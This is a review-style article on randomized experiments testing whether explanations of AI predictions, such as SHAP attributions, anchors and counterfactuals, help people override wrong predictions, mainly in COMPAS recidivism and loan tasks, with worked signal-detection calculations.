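# Can people use AI explanations to catch wrong predictions? The evidence from randomized experiments

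## The hope placed in explanations, and how catching errors is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model makes a prediction about a case and a person makes the decision. A judge sees a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and a loan officer sees a forecast of default. The person is free to disagree with the model, and is there largely because they are expected to do so when it is wrong. European regulators share this expectation. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only where it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make this oversight easier by showing people, next to each prediction, something about why the model made it.

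COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained their own simpler model on public COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida. It used five facts about each person (race, age, severity of the charge, number of prior convictions, and juvenile record) and got about 67% of cases right. The model predicted that a defendant named Nolan would reoffend. The one-sentence explanation was that it would have predicted the opposite if Nolan had been white.

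A judge who sees only "likely to reoffend" has little basis for deciding whether to trust the software, but the sentence about race gives the judge a specific reason to doubt this prediction. It also indicates that Nolan's case was a close call. Dodge and colleagues found 23 defendants whose prediction flipped when they changed the person's race, and the model's average confidence in those 23 predictions was 52%, barely better than a coin toss. The hope is that people who read explanations will "recognize and correct" wrong predictions, in the words of Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, 2021).

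Dodge and colleagues asked 160 online workers how fair the predictions were, not whether they were correct. Explanations like Nolan's lowered the fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The sentence about race also doesn't settle whether Nolan will reoffend. An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different from the explanation of a correct prediction and the reader knows enough to see the difference. For many errors, the explanation looks no different. Two defendants with the same five facts get the same prediction and the same explanation, even if one reoffends and the other doesn't.

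### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution shows how much each input counted for or against the prediction. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan requests, participants saw a bar chart with one bar for each attribute of the request. The length of a bar showed how much the attribute had contributed, and its sign showed the direction. The researchers computed the bars with SHAP, a widely used method that splits a prediction into contributions from its inputs. The experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) used a simpler display for defendants, colouring seven facts about a person according to whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. Dodge and colleagues used strings of plus and minus signs that described the model as a whole, so the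 signs were the same for every defendant. Researchers call an explanation of the whole model global and an explanation of a single case local.

An anchor is an if-then rule that gives conditions under which a model's prediction stays the same even if the other inputs change. For example, if a defendant has more than ten prior convictions and is under 30, then the model predicts reoffending. This rule is invented, but it has the same form as those Alufaisan and colleagues used. An anchor helps readers find errors mostly by showing them which inputs it leaves out. A reader who thinks the charge matters a great deal, for instance, can object that the rule doesn't include it.

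Nolan's sentence was a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Feature attribution explains a model's score, whereas a counterfactual explains which side of the decision threshold the score fell on, so the two can point to different features. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of an automated hiring system in which skill in the programming language Python ranks below other features in the attribution chart, although changing those higher-ranked features would not necessarily change the decision. In an example from *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), an applicant who is refused credit learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features, but not whether a smaller loan would have been approved. Some interfaces let people look for counterfactuals themselves. In the 2021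 experiments with the coloured facts, participants could edit a defendant's profile and see whether the prediction changed.

Another approach is to show similar past cases. Dodge and colleagues searched the training data for defendants who matched the one on screen and reported what percentage of them had the outcome the model predicted. A low percentage was a warning that the prediction might be wrong. The loan experiment also showed the three most similar past requests, but with the AI's own prediction for each. These predictions help a reader check whether the model is consistent, but they are much less useful for checking whether it is right, because the model can be wrong about all three requests in the same way.

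Language models have added another kind of explanation, a paragraph of ordinary prose that argues for the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write these explanations for visual puzzles and ChatGPT-5 write them for questions from the American law school admission test. Prose is the easiest format to read, but it may also be the most misleading. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that people given long textual explanations tend to believe the ones that sound plausible without closely checking the facts or the logic.

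### Why the experiments need three groups

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to know how people decide without it, both with no AI at all and with the AI's prediction alone. The standard experiment therefore randomly assigns participants to three groups, or arms. One group decides unaided, one sees only the prediction, and one sees the prediction with an explanation. Because assignment is random, differences between the groups' results come from what they saw or from chance.

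Alufaisan and colleagues ran this design with 300 online workers. Each worker did one of two tasks, either using COMPAS data to judge whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or using census data to judge whether a person had a high or low income. Each task had all three arms, with 50 people per arm. Everyone did 10 practice cases and then 50 test cases, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

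The income task shows why these experiments need a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. People given both were clearly more accurate than people who decided unaided (p < 0.001). But the AI was good at guessing incomes, and people who saw only its prediction also beat the unaided group. The difference between the two groups that saw predictions was small enough to be chance (p = 0.28). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, crediting the explanation would have been a "reasonable but flawed" inference.

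Researchers can use the unaided arm to test separately whether the advice helps at all. Without recruiting more participants, they can also compare the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. If the combination is more accurate than either alone, it has achieved complementary performance. This standard is demanding because people can improve a great deal on their unaided score and still be less accurate than the AI alone.

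There is a theoretical reason to expect little improvement from the second arm to the third. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that an explanation reworks the facts of the case and the prediction, both of which the person already has. A perfectly rational decision-maker who knew how facts, predictions and outcomes are related would make the same decision with or without it. An explanation can therefore help only by making up for human limits, for instance by directing attention or saving effort. Those limits are considerable, since hardly anyone who reads a risk score knows how the model behind it behaves.

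### What an override is

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's prediction. What experimenters can infer about the person from an override depends on whether they recorded the person's own opinion before showing the prediction.

In a concurrent design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and record only their final decision. If the AI predicts "will reoffend" and a participant answers "will not reoffend", that counts as an override, but researchers can't tell whether the participant weighed the advice and rejected it or barely looked at it. Similarly, a participant who agrees with the AI may have followed its advice or reached the same answer independently.

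In a decide-first design (the literature also says "sequential") the participant commits to an answer, then sees the advice, then answers again. This splits the possibilities open. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that matter, all of them in cases where the person and the AI start out on opposite sides:

- The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person stays put.
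- The person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person switches.
- The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches.
- The person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person stays put.

When a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, we can't tell whether they relied on it. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that their own answer was different. In a decide-first study, where people answer before seeing the advice, a person who overrides the AI has thus nearly always kept a first answer that differed from the AI's.

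The two scoring methods differ when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose the person thinks Nolan will reoffend, the AI predicts the same, the person sticks with that answer, and Nolan does not reoffend. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that the traditional method counts this as over-reliance, meaning that the person followed the AI when it was wrong. The advice didn't change the person's answer, though, and the newer method leaves such cases out. Studies that use the newer method report relative AI reliance, the share of correct contrary advice that people adopt, and relative self-reliance, the share of wrong contrary advice that they reject.

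Of the 22 experiments in that review, 20 used a decide-first procedure and 4 a concurrent one (some did both). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object to the decide-first procedure because in many real workplaces nobody writes down an opinion before seeing the software's prediction, and because people who have just committed to an answer may cling to it. A decide-first study can therefore make people look more stubborn than they would be at work. Cohen and colleagues, in one of their experiments, had participants answer alone, again after seeing the prediction, and a third time after seeing the explanation. This isolates the explanation's effect within each person, but participants have already had two chances to make up their minds before they see the explanation.

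### Three measures, and what accuracy hides

Studies in this literature rely mainly on three measures. The accuracy gain is the difference in the share of correct decisions between two arms of an experiment, so interpreting it requires knowing which arms are being compared. The override rate for wrong predictions is how often people reject the AI when it is wrong, which directly measures how often they catch errors. The agreement rate for correct predictions is how often people follow the AI when it is right, and failing to follow it in those cases is called under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and overriding wrong ones.

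When a task has more than two possible answers, a participant can reject a wrong prediction and still answer incorrectly. Cohen and colleagues count an error as recovered only if the participant also finds the right answer. With two options, rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so accuracy equals the share of predictions that are correct times the agreement rate on those predictions, plus the share that are wrong times the override rate on those.

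Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured accuracy, more than used any other objective measure. Schoeffer and colleagues use an example with ten cases to show that accuracy alone doesn't measure how well people catch errors. Suppose the AI is right in seven of the cases. A person who accepts all ten predictions catches no errors and scores 70%. A person who rejects all three wrong predictions, but also three correct ones, catches every error and also scores 70%.

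Accuracy can rise even when nobody has learned to spot wrong predictions. People who cannot tell good predictions from bad and follow this AI seven times in ten, at random, will be right 58% of the time on average. If an explanation persuades them to follow the AI nine times in ten, still at random, they will be right 66% of the time. The explanation would look like a success because accuracy would be eight points higher than in the prediction-only arm, but the share of wrong predictions that people override would have fallen from 30% to 10%.

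Overall accuracy is an average of how often people agree with the AI's correct predictions and how often they override its wrong ones, weighted by how often the AI is right or wrong. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, one extra percentage point of agreement with correct predictions raises accuracy by 0.7 points, and one lost point of overriding lowers it by 0.3. Accuracy therefore rises as long as people lose less than about 2.3 points of overriding for each point of agreement they gain. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, that limit is nine points. The more accurate the AI, the less an accuracy score reflects whether people notice its errors.

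### Readiness to follow advice, and the ability to judge it

Researchers need to separate two things that can both lead people to follow an AI more: a general readiness to take advice, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people pick out a signal against noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who watch over AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach to monitoring in general and adds that overseers must first be able to notice the relevant cues, which a badly designed screen, too little time or poor training can prevent.

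Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, turned the idea into a formula, as part of a comparison between giving people advice and collecting human and AI judgments independently. It needs four numbers. Call the person's own accuracy pH and the AI's accuracy pAI. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person adopts correct advice that contradicts their own view. The false alarm rate, FAR, is how often they adopt incorrect advice that contradicts their own view. The hit rate is relative AI reliance under another name, and relative self-reliance is one minus the false alarm rate. Then:

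accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person keeps their answer. The third covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches to the AI's answer. There is no term for cases where both start out wrong, because the model assumes that people do not change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

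Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), comes from the two rates:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes about −0.84. The underlying assumption is that each piece of advice seems more or less convincing to the person. Correct advice is more convincing on average, with considerable overlap, and d′ is the distance between the averages for correct and incorrect advice. A person with a d′ of zero adopts both equally often. The response bias, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values, and it measures how convincing advice must be before the person adopts it. It is positive for someone who rejects most contrary advice and negative for someone who adopts most of it.

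Realistic numbers make the model easier to grasp. In the COMPAS task of Alufaisan and colleagues, unaided people were right about 64% of the time and the AI about 69%. Across ten datasets, from skin cancer to faked videos, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct contrary advice in 34% of cases and rejected incorrect contrary advice in 80%, which makes the false alarm rate 0.20. Nobody measured all four numbers in one experiment, so the combination is an illustration, but a plausible one. The formula gives:

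0.64 × 0.69 + 0.64 × 0.31 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.69 × 0.34 = 0.685

That is 68.5% accuracy, with a d′ of about 0.43, which is poor. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of advice side by side, someone with this d′ would find the correct one more convincing about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One explanation might make the AI more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, raising both the hit rate and the false alarm rate by ten percentage points. Another might leave the hit rate unchanged and halve the false alarm rate.

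| | Prediction only | More persuasive | Better at exposing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts correct contrary advice (HR) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Adopts incorrect contrary advice (FAR) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 68.5% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Agreement with correct predictions | 76% | 80% | 76% |
| Override of wrong predictions | 51% | 45% | 58% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
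| c (response bias) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by half a percentage point. In a thousand cases, people now accept about 25 more correct predictions and catch about 20 fewer wrong ones. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would record a small benefit, even though people had become worse at catching errors, which the explanation was meant to help them do. An equal rise in the hit and false alarm rates changes accuracy by the size of the rise times the gap between the AI's accuracy and the person's, here 0.10 × 0.05. As long as the AI is more accurate than the person, persuasion alone therefore raises accuracy. Even an explanation that kept d′ at 0.43 while raising the hit rate to 0.44 would raise the false alarm rate to about 0.28, so people would accept more wrong predictions even though their ability to tell them from correct ones hadn't changed.

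The other explanation helps people catch more of the AI's errors, as hoped. Accuracy is two points higher than with the prediction alone, and the whole gain comes from errors caught. This is also the only column in which the person and the AI together beat the AI's own 69%. Accuracy could still rise much further, since a person who resolved every disagreement correctly would reach 89%.

One of the assumptions behind these figures is generous. Multiplying pH by pAI treats human and AI errors as independent, which means that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than any others. Berger and colleagues found that human choices tended to resemble the AI's when the AI was wrong. Where that happens, there are fewer errors for a person to catch than the formula suggests, with or without an explanation. Even if the errors are independent, people who are right 64% of the time start out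 sharing 36% of the AI's errors. If they never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, they can override at most 64% of its wrong predictions.

The two rates are also easier to measure in some experiments than in others. Researchers can count how often people switch in a decide-first study, but Berger and colleagues had to estimate this case by case in a study with separate groups and no first answers. If 40 of 100 unaided people disagree with the AI about a case, and only 30 of 100 advised people do, then 10 of a possible 40 have moved, and the estimated rate of adoption is 25%. If the advised group disagreed with the AI more often than the unaided group, they set the rate to zero. These estimates are rougher because people who move in opposite directions cancel each other out.

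Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the usual definition of over-reliance, which counts every case where someone follows a prediction that turns out to be wrong. This judges people by hindsight. Someone who is right 64% of the time and has no special insight into the case at hand does well to follow an AI that is right 69% of the time, even when it turns out to be wrong. The usual definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. In the first column of the table, the pair does slightly worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow it more, yet they follow about half of its wrong predictions, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing people's performance with how well a rational person would have done with the same information. They then split the shortfall into two parts: what people lost by following the AI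 too often or too seldom overall, and what they lost by following it in the wrong cases, which is the only part they count as a failure of discrimination.

Real experiments have produced the pattern in the middle column. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), when correct advice contradicted people's own judgment, those who saw explanations with examples adopted it more often than those who saw feature attributions (between 0.3% and 32.9% more, on a 99% confidence interval). They were also less likely than people without any explanation to keep their own correct judgment when the advice was wrong (between 1.0% and 24.6% less, on a 95% interval). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version. Written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another, but the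 improvement came from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and in 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance.

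## Recidivism experiments with crowd workers

Researchers who test explanations often ask people to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Courts in the United States already use software to help with this prediction, and public records show what many defendants went on to do. The best-known records cover defendants scored by COMPAS, Equivant's risk assessment program, which is one of the most widely used in the country. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains that COMPAS takes its input from 137 questions that defendants answer after arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

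In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of more than 10,000 people in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. ProPublica made its data public, and experimenters have used them since. They usually train their own, simpler models on the records, so "COMPAS" in these studies tends to refer to the defendants in the data, not the program that gives the advice.

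*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) measured how well ordinary people do on these cases without AI. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. The workers had little or no knowledge of criminal justice, but they were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a program that draws on 137 questions.

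Later experiments found similar accuracy, though the model's lead over people was somewhat larger. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan found that unaided workers were correct for 60.0% of COMPAS defendants and their model for 65.5%. On a second dataset, of people released before trial, workers were correct for 60.9% and the model for 68.4%. Random guessing would have scored 50% on both datasets. Berger and colleagues report that another team's model was 67% accurate for offenders in Pennsylvania. These models were wrong about a third of the time, so people had plenty of errors to catch.

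### What the explanation adds to the prediction

The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues is the most direct test of whether an explanation helps. It had 300 workers, two tasks and three arms: no AI, an AI prediction, and a prediction with an anchor explanation. The AI was right about 69% of the time on COMPAS defendants and 84% on incomes. The prediction helped people judge incomes, and the explanation added no significant benefit. On the COMPAS cases, even the prediction made no measurable difference, and every comparison between the three arms had a p-value above 0.75.

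Participants in both tasks followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the gap was wider for incomes. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People would show a gap even if they ignored the AI completely, so the gap alone doesn't show that they could spot some of the errors. If someone is right 64% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will give the same answer as the AI in 64% of the cases it gets right and in 36% of the cases it gets wrong, where both are mistaken. Because the design was concurrent, the results can't separate this kind of agreement from real scrutiny.

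Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions scored higher than the AI on their 50 cases. Ten of them had seen the prediction alone and four had also seen explanations, although Alufaisan and colleagues had expected explanations to help more people beat the AI. The difference comes entirely from the COMPAS task, where ten of the 50 people who saw only the prediction beat the AI, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so they are weak evidence that explanations did harm and no evidence that they helped.

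Part of the reason may be that people paid little attention to the explanations. Participants who saw an anchor did not take meaningfully longer to answer than those who saw only a prediction. When Alufaisan and colleagues asked people in the two AI arms how they made their decisions, 80 described using the facts of the case without mentioning the AI, 39 said they combined the facts with the AI's input, and 16 said they relied mainly on the AI. Self-reports like these are unreliable, since people who saw the AI's predictions of income clearly benefited from them.

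Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample size to have a better than 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they argue that a lack of statistical power doesn't explain their result. That claim is too strong for the COMPAS task. Unaided participants' scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. With that much variation and 50 people in each arm, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points between two arms, and the detectable difference is larger after a correction for multiple comparisons. The AI scored only 5.5 points higher than unaided people, so the experiment might have missed the improvement even if everyone in the prediction-only arm had always followed the AI.

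An experiment would need about 335 people per arm to detect a two-point benefit from explanations, like the one in the worked example of an explanation that exposes errors. Override rates are even harder to compare because each participant saw only about 15 wrong predictions about defendants, so the rates in two arms would have to differ by at least seven points for the difference to be detected reliably. The results therefore make a large benefit from anchors unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

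Small differences are even harder to detect in studies of professionals, who are harder to recruit. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) included 393 crowd workers across two rounds but only 29 domain experts. If researchers split 29 people into two groups, and their scores varied as much as those of the COMPAS participants, the researchers would probably detect only a difference of about ten points or more.

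*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a larger experiment with more precise answers. Green and Chen recruited 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers to judge defendants awaiting trial and 732 to judge loan applicants. Each worker saw 40 cases and estimated, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the risk that the defendant would miss trial or be arrested again, or that the applicant would default. One group worked without the model, one saw the model's estimate, and a third also saw which facts had noticeably raised or lowered it. Of the other three groups, one saw the estimate already filled in as the default answer, one saw it only after giving their own answer, and one saw it and then learned the true outcome after each case.

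Green and Chen scored each answer as one minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. A 30% forecast of a bad outcome scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the bad outcome doesn't happen and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it does. The table shows the average scores. The second row is a calculation for comparison, based on the share of bad outcomes in the experiment's cases (32.3% of defendants and 26.0% of loans).

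| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Answering "30%" in every case | 0.781 | 0.806 |
| People with the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who answer first, then see the estimate and revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People with the estimate and outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who saw explanations did better than those who worked alone but not significantly better than those who saw only the estimate. The comparison for defendants had 174 people in the explanation arm and 200 in the prediction-only arm, so it is stronger evidence than the COMPAS result of Alufaisan and colleagues. Green and Chen found a significant difference of 0.008 between people who answered first and people who saw the estimate straight away, so they would probably have detected a benefit from explanations much larger than that.

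The second row shows the score for giving every defendant the same estimate of roughly 30%, the overall share who get into trouble. This constant answer scored slightly higher than people who had both the facts of each case and the model's estimate. The model scored only about 0.02 better than the constant answer.

Outcome feedback made people's forecasts worse. After the first case, the share of answers about defendants that matched the model's estimate fell from 43% to an average of 26%. Each outcome either happened or didn't, and many participants seem to have responded by moving their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which this scoring rule penalizes heavily when they are wrong. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback after every case, but their participants only chose between two answers, so they couldn't make this mistake.

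### Whether people override the wrong predictions

When people answer on a scale, they can partly override the model. Green and Chen measured how far each answer had moved toward the model's estimate. If people working alone put a defendant's risk at 30% on average, the model's estimate is 50% and a participant answers 40%, the participant has moved halfway and the model's influence is 0.5. Green and Chen then tested whether the model had more influence in the cases where its estimate turned out to be better.

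For defendants, people in three of the five groups that saw estimates, including the one with explanations, relied less on the better estimates. The only result in the hoped-for direction came from loans, where people with explanations relied more on the better estimates (p = 0.006). But this is one of ten tests, and a simple correction for that raises the p-value to 0.06. The same kind of explanation also didn't lead people to rely more on the better estimates for defendants.

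Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) found more encouraging evidence in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* They had 559 Mechanical Turk workers each rate the risk of 30 COMPAS defendants from 0 to 10, and used Green and Chen's scoring. One group worked without the model, and another saw only the model's score. Two groups saw SHAP feature attributions, either the complete list or just the strongest factor in each direction. The last two saw three counterfactual examples for each defendant, describing changes that would have switched the prediction between high and low risk. The "diverse" examples could change any of the model's six inputs, while the "selective" examples could change only age, prior convictions and the degree of the charge.

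Workers who saw only the model's score closed 56% of the gap between unaided people and the model. The groups with explanations closed less: 54% with complete attributions, 47% with short ones, 45% with diverse counterfactuals and 38% with selective ones. None of the explanations significantly improved predictions over the score alone. When Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at cases where the model had wrongly rated someone as high or low risk, workers who saw diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than those who saw only the score (p < 0.05). The other three explanations didn't help.

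One participant's comment suggests how a counterfactual could expose an error. The worker noticed that the algorithm would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had *more* juvenile misdemeanours, which makes little sense and is a good reason to distrust the score. A list of the factors behind the actual prediction might not have revealed this. Other participants found the counterfactuals irrelevant or far-fetched, with extreme ages or very high numbers of convictions, and one complained that they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why."

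People shown diverse counterfactuals did better than the score-only group when the model was wrong, but slightly worse on average over all 30 cases. If both differences are real, they must have done worse when the model was right. An explanation would produce this pattern if it made people more likely to depart from the model without helping them tell wrong predictions from right ones. The improvement on wrong predictions could also be due to chance, because four explanations were each tested at p < 0.05. The finding needs a replication that also reports how people treated the correct predictions.

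In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had participants make their own judgment before seeing the model's prediction. This design suits the question better because it shows who changed their mind and in which direction. Each participant judged 32 cases. A control group saw predictions without explanations. The other four groups each saw predictions with one type of explanation: a ranking of features by their overall importance in the model, a feature attribution for the individual case, similar past cases, or a counterfactual. The 782 people in the first experiment predicted reoffending. The 561 in the second judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest, a subject most people feel they know less about.

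The value of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Wang and Yin tested whether each kind helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. According to the abstract of *Are Explanations Helpful?*, many explanations achieved none of these aims on the task people knew little about. On recidivism, feature attributions achieved more of them than other kinds did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's correctness. This is nearly the opposite of what Ibrahim and colleagues found for wrong predictions. Wang and Yin's experiment deserves more weight on this point because it had larger groups and recorded people's first answers, so the case for counterfactuals looks weak.

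People may override the model for reasons unrelated to whether it is wrong, such as a defendant's race. In the experiments by Green and Chen and by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants saw each defendant's race, although the model did not use it. Green and Chen's participants tended to raise the model's estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment four years later, participants lowered the scores of Black defendants more than those of white defendants. This difference was about four times as large when participants saw diverse counterfactuals as when they saw only the score. A few participants expressed concern about biased algorithms, and one wrote that this was why they tended to lower the scores of African-American defendants. At least that participant overrode the model because of a general belief about algorithms rather than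 the explanation on the screen.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which the explanations address this concern. People without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation that came in a low-bias and a high-bias version. The title refers to improved fairness, which is different from catching wrong predictions. Judging by the number of cases, the researchers seem to have paired both possible recommendations equally often with people who had reoffended and people who had not. If so, half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants would then have seen many more errors than a typical risk score makes, so their override rates would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

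### Unfamiliar defendants and editable profiles

People should have their best chance of catching a model's errors when a case is unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues tested this by training their models only on older defendants, aged at least 25 in the pretrial data and 26 in the COMPAS data, and including younger ones in the experiment. The models were about ten percentage points less accurate on the younger defendants. For each dataset, 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers each judged ten older and ten younger defendants after a short training phase.

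Liu and colleagues also tested whether explanations work better when people can explore them. Some participants saw a fixed display of coloured facts, and others could also edit the defendant's profile. The six groups of 216 people received different combinations of these displays during training and the test, and one group received no AI help. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment compares fixed with interactive explanations but can't isolate the effect of having an explanation.

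None of the combinations significantly changed accuracy on either recidivism dataset. People who could edit the profiles were no better at rejecting wrong predictions than people with the fixed display. In the pretrial data, they agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, though the difference from the fixed display was not significant. They found the AI's help more useful. They were also more likely than other participants to say that age and the type of offence had influenced them most in the pretrial data, and race and sex in the COMPAS data. Liu and colleagues suggest that letting people experiment with a profile may reinforce their existing ideas about who commits crimes.

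In the pretrial data, people agreed with fewer of the model's wrong predictions about young defendants, the unfamiliar cases, than about older ones. The same was true of people who worked alone, who could not have detected the model's errors because they never saw its predictions. The model had applied a pattern from older defendants to younger ones, and people using their own judgment happened to give different answers more often. Their accuracy also fell, from 60.9% on familiar cases to 55.9% on unfamiliar ones, where the model's accuracy was 55.0%.

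On those same unfamiliar cases, people who could see predictions and explanations during the test agreed with significantly more of the model's wrong predictions than people without any help did. Their accuracy didn't drop noticeably, so they must also have agreed with more of its correct predictions. When people and the model are about equally accurate, this pattern is what we would expect if the help persuades people to follow the model but doesn't make them better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

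In pilot interviews, fifteen students thought aloud while they used the system, and they tended to reject predictions when the explanation clashed with their intuitions. One saw that a drug offence had raised the predicted risk, considered drug offences minor, and answered that the defendant would comply. Another asked why a violent offence should lower the risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious consequences may be more careful while they await trial. A surprising pattern can still be real, so people who treat every surprise as an error will override correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

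### Why rearrest is a hard test

In all these experiments, a prediction is wrong if it didn't match what the defendant later did. If 65 of 100 defendants with the same recorded facts will reoffend, the best prediction for each is that they will, and it will be wrong 35 times. The explanation is identical in all 100 cases, so it can't help anyone tell the 35 from the 65. Overriding one of these predictions reduces a person's chance of being right from 65% to 35%. Following the model is therefore sensible, but experimenters will record it as over-reliance in the 35 cases where the prediction was wrong. Guo and colleagues raised this hindsight problem, which affects few tasks as badly as recidivism prediction.

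Much of the error in these models seems unavoidable, though nobody knows exactly how much. COMPAS can draw on answers to 137 questions, the models in the experiments use five to seven facts, and crowd workers read a paragraph, yet all of them are right roughly 60% to 70% of the time. If better use of the facts could greatly improve the predictions, one of these approaches would probably be clearly more accurate than the others by now.

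The outcome data are also imperfect because police records show new arrests rather than new crimes. Someone who reoffends without being caught is recorded as not having reoffended, and a participant who correctly predicted the crime is marked wrong. For pretrial release, researchers can only use defendants whom a court released, because nobody knows what the others would have done. The defendants who looked most dangerous to a judge are therefore underrepresented, and in these cases a careful participant might have found it easiest to correct a model that rated the risk too low.

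Another difficulty is that people and models make many of the same mistakes. On familiar cases in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants did not agree significantly more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones, even when they worked alone. In the pretrial data, people working alone were right 60.9% of the time and the model 68.4%, so they must have given the same answer as the model in about 80% of cases, whether it was right or wrong, without seeing its predictions. Presumably they had drawn the same conclusions from the same few facts, such as a long record of arrests. They disagreed with only about one in five of the model's errors, or about six cases in every hundred. In the other cases the model got wrong, people would have had to abandon an answer they shared with the model because of an explanation that pointed to the facts behind that answer.

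A judge in a real court may have information that the model lacks, such as that a defendant has just found a job or has threatened a witness. An explanation could then help by showing that the model didn't take this into account. The crowd workers saw only the facts given to the model and, at most, the defendant's race and sex. Their results are good evidence that explanations do little for people who have no more information than the model, but much weaker evidence about people who have more. Testing the latter would require experiments in which participants have outside information.

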